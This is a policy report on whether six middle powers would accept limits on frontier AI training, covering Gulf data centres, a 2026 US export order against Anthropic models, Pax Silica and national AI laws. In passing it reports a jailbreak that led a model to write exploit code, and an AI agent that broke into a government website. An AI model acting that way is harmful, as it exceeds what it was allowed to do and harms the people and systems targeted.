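In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of the site. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

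Emirati officials have been revising the plan since then. The Straits Times, citing people familiar with the project, reports that the single campus will probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering underground halls and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north. The redesign also includes interceptors and electronic jamming against drones. G42 says work is progressing as planned, and the first phase should continue with some added protection.

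A dispersed campus is less useful for frontier training. The largest training runs link tens of thousands of chips so closely that they work as one machine, which is harder to do between distant sites. Dispersal affects inference much less, because each site can serve its own users. The change therefore pushes the UAE further towards running other people's models.

The war has not visibly delayed the first 200 megawatts, though the deadline is now very close. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a paid press release of 17 November, still described them as due this year. State-backed companies kept building after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the war, and Humain says its 6-gigawatt plan is on schedule (Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026)). Nobody outside the project knows how much time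 or money the redesign will add to the later phases.

Insurance is another likely cost. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so the owner of a data centre next to an air base needs separate cover or a government that will bear the loss. Abu Dhabi can afford to rebuild a damaged data hall, but replacing the chips quickly would be harder, and an American tenant might decide to keep its most important work in the United States.

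The war also brought the UAE easier access to chips. The Commerce Department cited the country's support during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason for the July upgrade (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)). Saudi Arabia has not received the same status. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

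### What a slowdown would cost a host and a shareholder

The lock-in argument fits the Gulf states poorly. Neither is likely to build the world's best model with or without a cap, so the value of the lost chance, (p − q)B, is small. Their losses would be compliance costs, K, mostly in the form of lower rents and share prices.

Under the draft treaty, a data centre within reach of billions of users could still earn rent from inference. But chips that American developers no longer needed for training would compete for that work, and rents would probably fall. Long leases would delay the owner's losses, because tenants would have to keep paying the agreed rent until the leases ended.

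Shareholders could lose money sooner. MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it raised $49 billion for an AI fund in 2026, with a target of over $100 billion in assets (Zawya, *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*). Gulf funds were also discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion OpenAI financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Investors pay such prices because they expect much stronger models, and a cap would immediately lower those expectations.

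MGX might accept pacing more easily than the founder of a single laboratory would. An investor that owns shares in three rivals gains little when one overtakes another, and it saves money if all three spend less on competing.

Humain ties its investments and data centres together more closely. Its planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. A slowdown would therefore hurt both its investments and its tenants.

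An American-led limit could also help the Gulf. If Washington restricted large training runs to approved data centres and made new approvals hard to get, sites that already had licensed chips, identity checks and reporting would become scarce and more valuable. If the agreement also limited chip production, as the draft treaty would allow, the chips in those sites would gain value too.

This poses two problems for Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. First, most of their capacity has not been built. The 200 megawatts due in 2026 are 4% of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity, so a rule that protected existing sites could leave the other 96% unbuilt. Second, American support for Gulf data centres is partly motivated by competition with China. The Middle East Institute, for example, argues that the United States must expand in the Gulf to build more computing capacity than China. If Washington and Beijing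 agreed to stop trying to outbuild each other, Washington would have less reason to approve chips for the Gulf. Both problems would shrink as more capacity came online, and a host with 5 gigawatts already running might well prefer a limit on newcomers.

For now, official statements favour expansion. In October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described AI services as a possible export for the UAE (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). The supercomputer in India that Joshi describes is an early example. The UAE reaffirmed in July that it would match its spending at home with investment in American data centres. Security comes up mainly as a reason to trust the Gulf with more chips, and Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has made that case for the new export status (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).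 None of these statements rejects a limit on training, but the plans behind them depend on demand for computing power growing well into the 2030s.

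## Dependence on American chips and models

The United States is slow to license chip sales to the Gulf, but governments can plan around the delay. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied the same body of law to two finished AI models, and foreign users lost access to them in one evening.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organisations that defend software and infrastructure. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the program in early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

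The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It barred access for any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. The company switched both models off for everyone, but its older models kept working. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards.

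The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on items that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is hard to reconcile with an order that also covered Canadians and Japanese. The Commerce Department had also published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned.

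The evidence behind the order came from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied allies a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

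### The terms on which access returned

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all of them were American. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

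Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic was still discussing international Glasswing partners with the US government when the controls ended. Gupta (2026) reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that only Glasswing's original participants could use the model in early July. Gupta attributes this to export restrictions that Washington had kept, which contradicts Anthropic's account. Either way, India's government was still waiting for access.

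In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the US government, and no other government, early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. French and Korean customers regained access to Fable 5 under a deal they had no part in, and the deal does not prevent Washington from issuing another order.

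Until 26 June, other countries could have treated the episode as a private quarrel, because Anthropic had been feuding with the Trump administration for months. That day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at Washington's request and told the government who the partners were.

### Reactions in the six states

France reacted most loudly. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said on 16 June that the country should not depend on partners who could turn off "the access tap", according to Arab News' *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026). But at the G7 summit in Evian the next day, Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, though he described their response as "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reports that he also urged the G7 democracies to regulate advanced systems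 together and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The summit discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

Japan had more to lose immediately, because its government and some of its banks had gained access to Mythos by 5 June. Yet the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, worried less about losing the models than about their release. At a press conference on 16 June (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026), she said that three days of worldwide availability might have increased the risk of cyberattacks, and that the United States still owed Japan an official explanation. She said most-favoured treatment would be enough for Japan if the United States was going to control what it disclosed. She also mentioned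 that OpenAI's chief technology officer was in Japan that day, so Japan's fallback was a second American supplier.

Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency had joined Glasswing only on 2 June. *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026) reports that they had login details but had not started using Mythos in earnest. The science ministry said it was calmly establishing the facts. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, warned that this could happen again at any time and that countries needed their own capabilities for when it did.

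S Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said India was still seeking a place in Glasswing but could not wait for one. The ministry had begun testing critical code with other models, which he considered 60–70% as capable as Mythos. By 25 June, American officials had assured India of continued access to advanced AI, according to headlines collected in the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026).

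The UAE moved closer to Washington. On 1 July its commercial attaché to the United States wrote that the country was "all in on the United States" for AI (Almheiri 2026, *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*). Later that month it received the easier chip rules. Saudi Arabia's Humain still needed American licences for its chips, which gave Riyadh little reason to start a dispute over a chatbot.

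### How a safety rule comes to look like control

In the United States, the order looked like a response to a security flaw, but users abroad lost a service without notice. The US government did not publish its evidence, so foreign officials could not judge whether the danger was real. American organisations were also the first to get exemptions. A minister who has been through this has good reason to ask who will decide on exceptions under the next safety proposal.

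*Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, calls the order the arrival of the "kill switch" and connects it to a revival of the idea that AI poses catastrophic or existential risks. It traces that idea to a strategy of the big technology companies, which argue that the most advanced systems are so dangerous that only a few firms should hold them. The Council says this argument lets the firms justify tighter control and keep the revenue. In its 15 June summary, the Council states outright that talk of existential risk serves to justify locking down the best models.

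This explanation does not fit the June order well. A government that generally favours deregulation shut down Anthropic's two best products for almost three weeks, and Anthropic objected in public. The council has a better case on the company's earlier conduct, because Anthropic had argued that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had provided the legal argument for the order in its own publicity.

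The council also generalises from an export control to other kinds of rules. As Chatham House notes, restricting a model just before release does not slow frontier development. A cap on training would have constrained Anthropic without suddenly cutting off service to its foreign customers.

Even so, suspicion could lead a government to reject a cap. In the earlier inequality, it lowers the government's estimate of q, the state's chance of reaching the frontier under a limit. The near-frontier state in the worked example valued the limit's safety benefit at 20, faced compliance costs of 5 and had a 0.30 chance of reaching the frontier without a limit, so it would sign if q was above 0.15. Under a loose cap that let it catch up, q was 0.60. If its government came to believe that Washington would exempt American companies, it might put q at 0.10 and refuse the same cap.

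The official reactions only partly support this mechanism. Macron and Katayama both accepted that the models could be dangerous. They wanted a say in the controls, or at least good treatment under them, and neither used the order as an argument against regulating frontier AI. The council's suspicion also predates the order, since its note makes the same criticism of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, the first international summit on AI safety. The order probably confirmed that suspicion for people who already held it.

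### Whether policy changed after June

Rhetoric changed within days, at least in France, where presidential candidates from across the political spectrum called for less dependence on American AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the conservative candidate Bruno Retailleau calling the order a "wake-up call" and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe comparing AI to electricity.

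The order's effect on spending is harder to show. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package targets €422 billion of investment over a decade, although the Commission had not decided how to finance it.

Lecornu announced France's €655 million for AI on 16 June, along with the domestic intelligence agency's decision to stop working with the American data company Palantir. Both were probably planned before the order, which came only four days earlier. A government answer recorded by the Assemblée nationale describes the new money as a continuation of earlier plans. The order may have brought the announcement forward, and it certainly strengthened Lecornu's speech.

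On 19 June France also declared defence AI an essential security interest. The Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) gives as reasons the changing battlefield and the need to be ready for a major war by 2030, both of which predate the order.

Japan released a draft revision of its national AI plan on the same day, six months after adopting the original. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the draft cites Mythos as a reason for the revision because it showed how quickly the technology was advancing. South Korean officials gave a similar reason in September, when they announced the frontier project. A government could have learned this from Mythos in April, before anyone abroad lost access to it.

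India shows the clearest sign of a change in policy. After the order, the central government asked its planning body, Niti Aayog, to find gaps in the country's AI strategy and recommend ways to fill them, according to the Free Press Journal. Krishnan's ministry was also encouraging departments to spend at least 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity. These steps had started within a month and cost little compared with training a frontier model.

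### Pax Silica

Most of the allies talking about independence were also joining Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supplies of critical minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. It aims to make its members less dependent on vulnerable supply chains, which in practice largely means Chinese ones. According to ITIF (2026), seven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, signed its declaration in December 2025, and the group had 25 signatories by August 2026. The AI Opportunity Statement, a 35-country text, is separate.

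The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and India joined in February at the AI summit in New Delhi. India's entry was a diplomatic success for Washington, which wants large democracies to build on American technology. Membership also gave India a claim to better treatment. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should use Pax Silica to ask for the same access as close allies, instead of relying on case-by-case favours.

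Saudi Arabia had still not joined Pax Silica in January. Gulf News' *Major move* reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, had held a first round of talks with Riyadh but pointed out that the two countries already had a large AI deal of their own. The list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), published in late June, still did not include Saudi Arabia.

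France belongs to Pax Silica only through the European Union, and it delayed the EU's entry. On 27 March, EU governments failed to authorise the Commission to start talks because France would have voted against it, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026) reports that French diplomats denied France was alone, saying seven other members also wanted clarification and objected to Washington's refusal to negotiate.

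Euronews (2026) reports that France wanted to know who would run Pax Silica, how it related to the G7, and whether it would weaken the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* describes a harsher French argument, that the pact was an attempt to colonise Europe. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands supported the pact, and the Commission reassured the doubters that the declaration was not legally binding.

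The Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off. Membership had not protected any signatory from the order, which treated Japan and South Korea, two of the first to sign, like every other foreign country. The EU signed anyway because it cannot make enough advanced chips for itself and the political declaration required little of it. Because the declaration is non-binding, it also gives signatories no right to a model.

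### Whether sovereign programs reduce dependence

Researchers at Stanford HAI argue that many sovereign AI programs change the form of a country's dependence without removing it. The French council partly agrees. It warns that data centres in France would not stop the US government from switching off an American service, and that they will do little for sovereignty if American companies take most of the computing power.

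But some forms of dependence are much easier to manage than others. Users of a rented model can lose access in an evening, as they did in June. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own chips would have until the servers wore out, perhaps three to seven years, to find another supplier or repair the relationship. That extra time makes the arrangement worth paying for, even though the government still depends on its suppliers.

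The best open-weight models are Chinese. Indian companies were already considering Alibaba's Qwen and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, because they can run them cheaply in India, but Jaspreet Bindra of the firm AI&Beyond warned that Washington might read widespread use of them as a political signal. Companies that switch are unlikely to return to American models soon, since they would have to repeat their performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. India is Anthropic's second-largest market by industry estimates, so the order may have reduced the influence of American developers, which it was supposed to protect.

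The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that only a real attempt at the frontier would count. The June order supports this view in one respect, because governments wanted Mythos for finding software flaws that other models missed, and a national model two years behind would not have replaced it. But such an attempt is hard to fund, and even South Korea's frontier project spends far less than a leading laboratory.

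Pooling resources would help with the cost. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told the G7 that democracies should also aim to produce the world's second most capable AI. But Japan's 44-member consortium has not yet shown that it can produce a good model, and a consortium of governments would be harder to run. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubts the race is worth its cost if the gap is only a few percentage points, and would rather see Europe build smaller, more efficient models.

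Chatham House and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, favour specialisation and coalitions. A state that makes something the superpowers need can threaten to withhold it, and several such states have more leverage together. South Korea already has this leverage because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips, but both companies still lost access to Mythos on 12 June. Seoul could have threatened to withhold the chips, but that would have hurt its own exporters within days over a model they had barely started to use. Such a threat is more credible in a long dispute about chips than in a short one about software.

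## What the six states' own laws require of frontier developers

A law is better evidence than a speech of what a state will accept, because passing one takes months of bargaining, provokes domestic opposition and binds the next government. None of the six states has a law that caps training. France and South Korea have thresholds that trigger legal duties, France through EU law and South Korea through its own. The other four have no binding rule aimed at the developers of large models. Most of this evidence therefore concerns duties and bears on caps only indirectly.

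### The dispute of November 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. ChatGPT came out while legislators were still working on the Act, and the European Parliament added binding duties for foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on. By autumn 2023, negotiators were discussing a tiered version with heavier duties for the most powerful models.

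France, Germany and Italy then objected. In a joint paper that November, they argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, so the Act should regulate applications. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. A new European body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Developers would face no penalties at first, though governments could add them later if developers broke the codes.

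Mistral, then about seven months old, lobbied for much the same thing. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly argued for regulating products instead of models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was by then a Mistral adviser and shareholder, warned that the Act could kill the company. Germany also had a developer to protect, Aleph Alpha. Italy had none of comparable size but still signed, so protecting a domestic developer cannot be the whole explanation.

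GZERO Media is only partly right to describe the French effort as an unsuccessful attempt to water down the Act for firms like Mistral. The deal of December 2023 did make the duties binding, but the heavier ones begin at 10^25 FLOP, a level no European developer had come close to. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about twice that. Emmanuel Macron still complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. France held out until early February 2024 and then joined a unanimous vote for the text.

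France's behaviour does not fit the lock-in argument. Duties that apply only above a threshold a follower's models have not reached burden the leaders first, so a government worried about staying second should have welcomed them. France seems more concerned with protecting a young company from future paperwork.

### What the AI Act requires now

Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the Commission, run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Open-weight models are not exempt from these extra duties. A developer may argue that its model does not carry systemic risk despite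 its size, as Schwab and colleagues note. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as carrying systemic risk.

A July 2025 code of practice sets out the details. For loss of control, meaning an AI system that people can no longer correct or shut down, it commits developers not to proceed while the risk is unacceptable. This is the closest thing to a frontier limit in European rules, but it is weak because developers judge the risk themselves and, as Schwab and colleagues point out, the code binds only those who sign it.

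MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* reports a July 2025 open letter in which companies asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The request covered both the duties on models, due the following month, and the rules for high-risk uses, due in August 2026. The Commission refused, and the model duties took effect on schedule. Mistral had by then announced that it would sign the code, so it could evidently accept the duties it had just asked to postpone.

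In November 2025 the French and German governments called for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules, which was less than their companies had asked for. The Commission then proposed moving most of those rules to December 2027 at the latest, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package became law in 2026 and left the core model duties in place. It removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid, according to Schwab and colleagues, and some providers now report incidents directly to the Commission's AI Office instead of to national authorities. The main postponement helps companies that use AI to screen job applicants or assess loans, but does little for Mistral as a developer.

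Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the model duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. An American laboratory could still train a model and sell it elsewhere. Mistral depends more on European customers, so a withdrawal would probably hurt it more.

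A rough estimate of 10^25 FLOP for Large 4 now puts Mistral at about the Act's threshold. The Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, so Large 4 is more likely to be above the threshold. If so, Mistral has crossed a threshold that it was below in 2023 and that has not been lowered since.

### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties on large systems, and ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) explains that a system must meet three conditions before they apply:

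- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

The operator must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development and use, set up a system to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. A model trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but would not be subject to these Korean requirements.

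The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bases its choice of 10^26 on foreign practice and technical progress, citing the American standard. It describes the approach as promotion more than regulation, and the statute has the same emphasis. In the Ministry's English contents list (2026), 17 articles deal with developing the technology and the industry, 10 deal with ethics and trust, and only Article 32 is specifically about safety duties.

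The maximum fine is tiny, at 30 million won (about $21,000) according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. That is roughly a thirteenth of the ministry's budget for each chip in its frontier project. The Korean law firm BKL lists failure to comply with a corrective order among the breaches that can lead to a fine, so a developer that neglected its safety duty would normally be fined only if it ignored such an order. The ministry can also order a suspension, which would matter far more to a company with millions of Korean users.

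The ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except where there is serious harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. However, it rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, as Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

No Korean model is known to cross the threshold. In September 2025 the ministry thought no foreign model did either, though it expected some to soon, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. That was already doubtful, because Epoch AI's estimates put xAI's Grok 3 well above 10^26. But many models still fall below the threshold, including most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The first Korean model to cross it may come from the government's own frontier project, and the state would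 then part-own the developer it has to supervise.

The law also requires no review before release. South Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, all after release, and Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that officials have no legal way to receive a model earlier. By then, five American companies were giving the US government access to models before launch. The Korean ministry replied that its institute was unusual in publishing test results for a commercial model, Kakao's Kanana. Publishing results may help customers, but it happens too late to delay a dangerous release.

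윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, reread the Act after American executives began calling for a slowdown. 윤 sees a shared concern in the two approaches, since both add safety requirements as systems become more capable, but says the Korean design avoids a general brake on development. That seems right, because the Act contains no waiting period and does not stop a developer that has done its risk assessment from starting a larger run.

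### Japan and the Hiroshima code

Japan prefers voluntary codes and has done more than most countries to spread them. As G7 chair in 2023, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct that October. The code calls for developers of the most advanced systems to test them before and after release, publish their limitations, share information about incidents and protect model weights. Developers don't have to sign the code, and there is no penalty for breaking it.

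Schwab and colleagues say the Hiroshima Process was the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by capability. About three weeks after it came out, France, Germany and Italy, all G7 members, proposed that the EU settle for codes of conduct for foundation models, an approach close to what they had just agreed with Japan.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, created a headquarters under the prime minister and required a national AI plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and issue guidance. The Act has no fines or compute threshold, so Noetra, the state-funded consortium, could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2028 without triggering any special duty in Japan, although selling the model in Europe would bring it under the EU's rules.

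Government guidance in Japan can be more binding in practice than in law. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets and officials to verify a system before release and again after a major update. Developers that do not sell to the government can ignore this guideline.

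### India's guidelines

India came closest of the six to a permission system, but only for two weeks. On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get government approval before offering AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Start-ups and investors protested, a minister explained that the advisory was not meant for start-ups, and a revised version on 15 March dropped the requirement. The requirement covered public release and did not depend on the size of a training run. Still, the government of a country far behind the frontier withdrew a restriction on AI because domestic companies objected.

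The *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 recommend relying on existing law for now. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". To address loss of control, they call for human approval before an AI system takes a critical action, but nothing enforces this. They also propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies could report without fear of punishment. Schwab and colleagues found that India was the only jurisdiction in their study to deliberately leave out penalties. This may be sensible, because companies hide accidents when reporting them leads to penalties.

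The only binding Indian rule in the study, from February 2026, covers online intermediaries such as social networks. An intermediary that fails to act on certain unlawful material loses its legal protection for what users post. The rule has no compute threshold and does not apply to model developers as such. Even an EU-style threshold would probably not have covered Sarvam, given the chips it had in 2025.

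### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

On paper, the UAE prohibits more AI capabilities than any other state. Schwab and colleagues found 24 prohibitions on what AI systems can do, rather than on how people use them, and ten are Emirati. One, in the country's ethics principles, rules out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive humans. But these provisions are mostly phrased as "should", and no agency is required to check compliance.

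The only binding provisions the study found in the UAE come from data-protection rules in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial laws. They restrict commercial deployment of some AI systems. The central bank also expects an annual outside review of the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers, and a bank that ignored this would risk its licence. None of this applies to a training run in Abu Dhabi. The UAE set up a federal AI authority with enforcement powers in June 2026, so it could turn some of the principles into rules fairly quickly.

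Saudi Arabia likewise relies on ethics principles and guidelines, issued by its data and AI authority. The draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would let some data centres in the kingdom operate under the law of a foreign state. An American developer could then train a model there under American rules. Saudi Arabia would in effect accept whatever limits the foreign government had adopted, even if it had adopted none.

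| State | Cap, duty or neither | Compute threshold | Maximum fine on a developer | Does a domestic model cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Duty, through EU law | 10^25 FLOP | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably: Mistral Large 4 |
| South Korea | Duty | 10^26 FLOP, plus two other conditions | 30 million won, mostly deferred | None known |
| Japan | Neither | None | None | No threshold |
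| India | Neither | None | None specific to models | No threshold |
| UAE | Neither | None | None specific to models | No threshold |
| Saudi Arabia | Neither | None | None specific to models | No threshold |

### Comparison with other middle powers

The study by Schwab and colleagues covers all of the six states except Saudi Arabia. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 instruments and recorded 205 absences, each for a completed search that found nothing.

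Only 85 of the provisions are binding. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea eight. The number of provisions is a poor guide to their force. The UAE has 32 in total and Japan 25, compared with South Korea's 16, but none of Japan's are binding. France has no binding national AI law that imposes duties on general-purpose models, so only EU law constrains Mistral. Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU and South Korea make a duty depend on a property of the model itself.

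According to the study's abstract, only the EU has a binding evaluation duty for developers, but a later passage counts Article 30 of the Korean Act as one. The ministry's contents list titles Article 30 "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which sounds like help for companies rather than a requirement. The abstract is probably right, although the risk assessment under Article 32 would be hard to do without some testing.

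Other limits affect the comparison more. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions by hand and based their categories partly on the AI Act, which made the EU likely to score well. They left out defence and national security, where a government might keep its strictest controls. They examined what the texts require but not how officials apply them, and interviewed experts on only three countries, including Japan. The study stops at the end of July, before this autumn's debate about slowing down.

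One pattern in the data favours the claim that states near the frontier resist limits. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding duties in the sample, while several countries with larger AI industries have chosen voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues suggest there may be an inverse relation but do not claim to have shown one. None of the four bills has passed, and a government gives up little by drafting one. The pattern also does not hold among the six, where the two states with the best models have the heaviest duties. South Korea wrote its own duties, while France is subject to duties it tried to weaken.

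### Whether light rules mean opposition

A government may have light rules because it has no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues think this explains why most middle powers write rules for the banks, platforms and public bodies they can reach. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft for the project behind *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026). The report similarly describes middle powers as constrained by the power of foreign companies and inclined to soft law. On this reading, Japan's lack of a compute threshold does not show whether it supports limits on frontier AI.

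But a state can regulate foreign developers that operate in its market. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies, such as those with a million daily Korean users, to appoint a local representative if they have no office there. Australia, which has no frontier developer either, announced plans in November 2026 for mandatory independent evaluations and incident reports, after OpenAI notified it that an AI agent had broken into a government website. ZDNet Korea reports that the duties would cover frontier companies that want to do business there and that a new regulator would enforce them. Australia has yet to announce the details and timetable.

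Market size therefore matters as well as the presence of a developer. The reply is convincing for the UAE, which has about 11 million people and needs American companies to fill its data centres. It is less convincing for Japan and India, whose markets are big enough that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably accept some duties to stay in them. Both governments could have imposed such duties but chose voluntary rules, which is evidence that they dislike binding duties and weaker evidence that they would oppose caps. Japan might reasonably think that a Japanese cap would be pointless while the largest training runs take place in the United States, and still agree to one that the United States and China had accepted first.

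## What the Paris summit's turn to investment shows

Governments rarely pass laws on frontier AI, but they have signed a joint text at each of four international summits since 2023. The Paris summit of February 2025 matters most for the lock-in argument. France has one of the strongest AI developers outside the two superpowers, and it shifted the focus of the summits from safety to investment. This could be an early sign that near-frontier states resist limits, or France could have had other reasons.

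### Four summits and their declarations

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Britain | South Korea and Britain | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Severe risk in the joint text | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Plan to define when risks become severe | Earlier voluntary commitments "noted" | No mention |
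| Company commitments | Government testing before release | 16 companies promise to stop if risks stay too high | Open-source tools that need less compute | 13 companies promise usage data and tests in more languages |
| Money announced | No figure in the declaration | No figure in the declarations | €109 billion for France, €200 billion for the EU | Over $200 billion for India |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
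| Signatories among the six | All | Leaders: France, Japan, South Korea. Ministers: all | All except Saudi Arabia | All |

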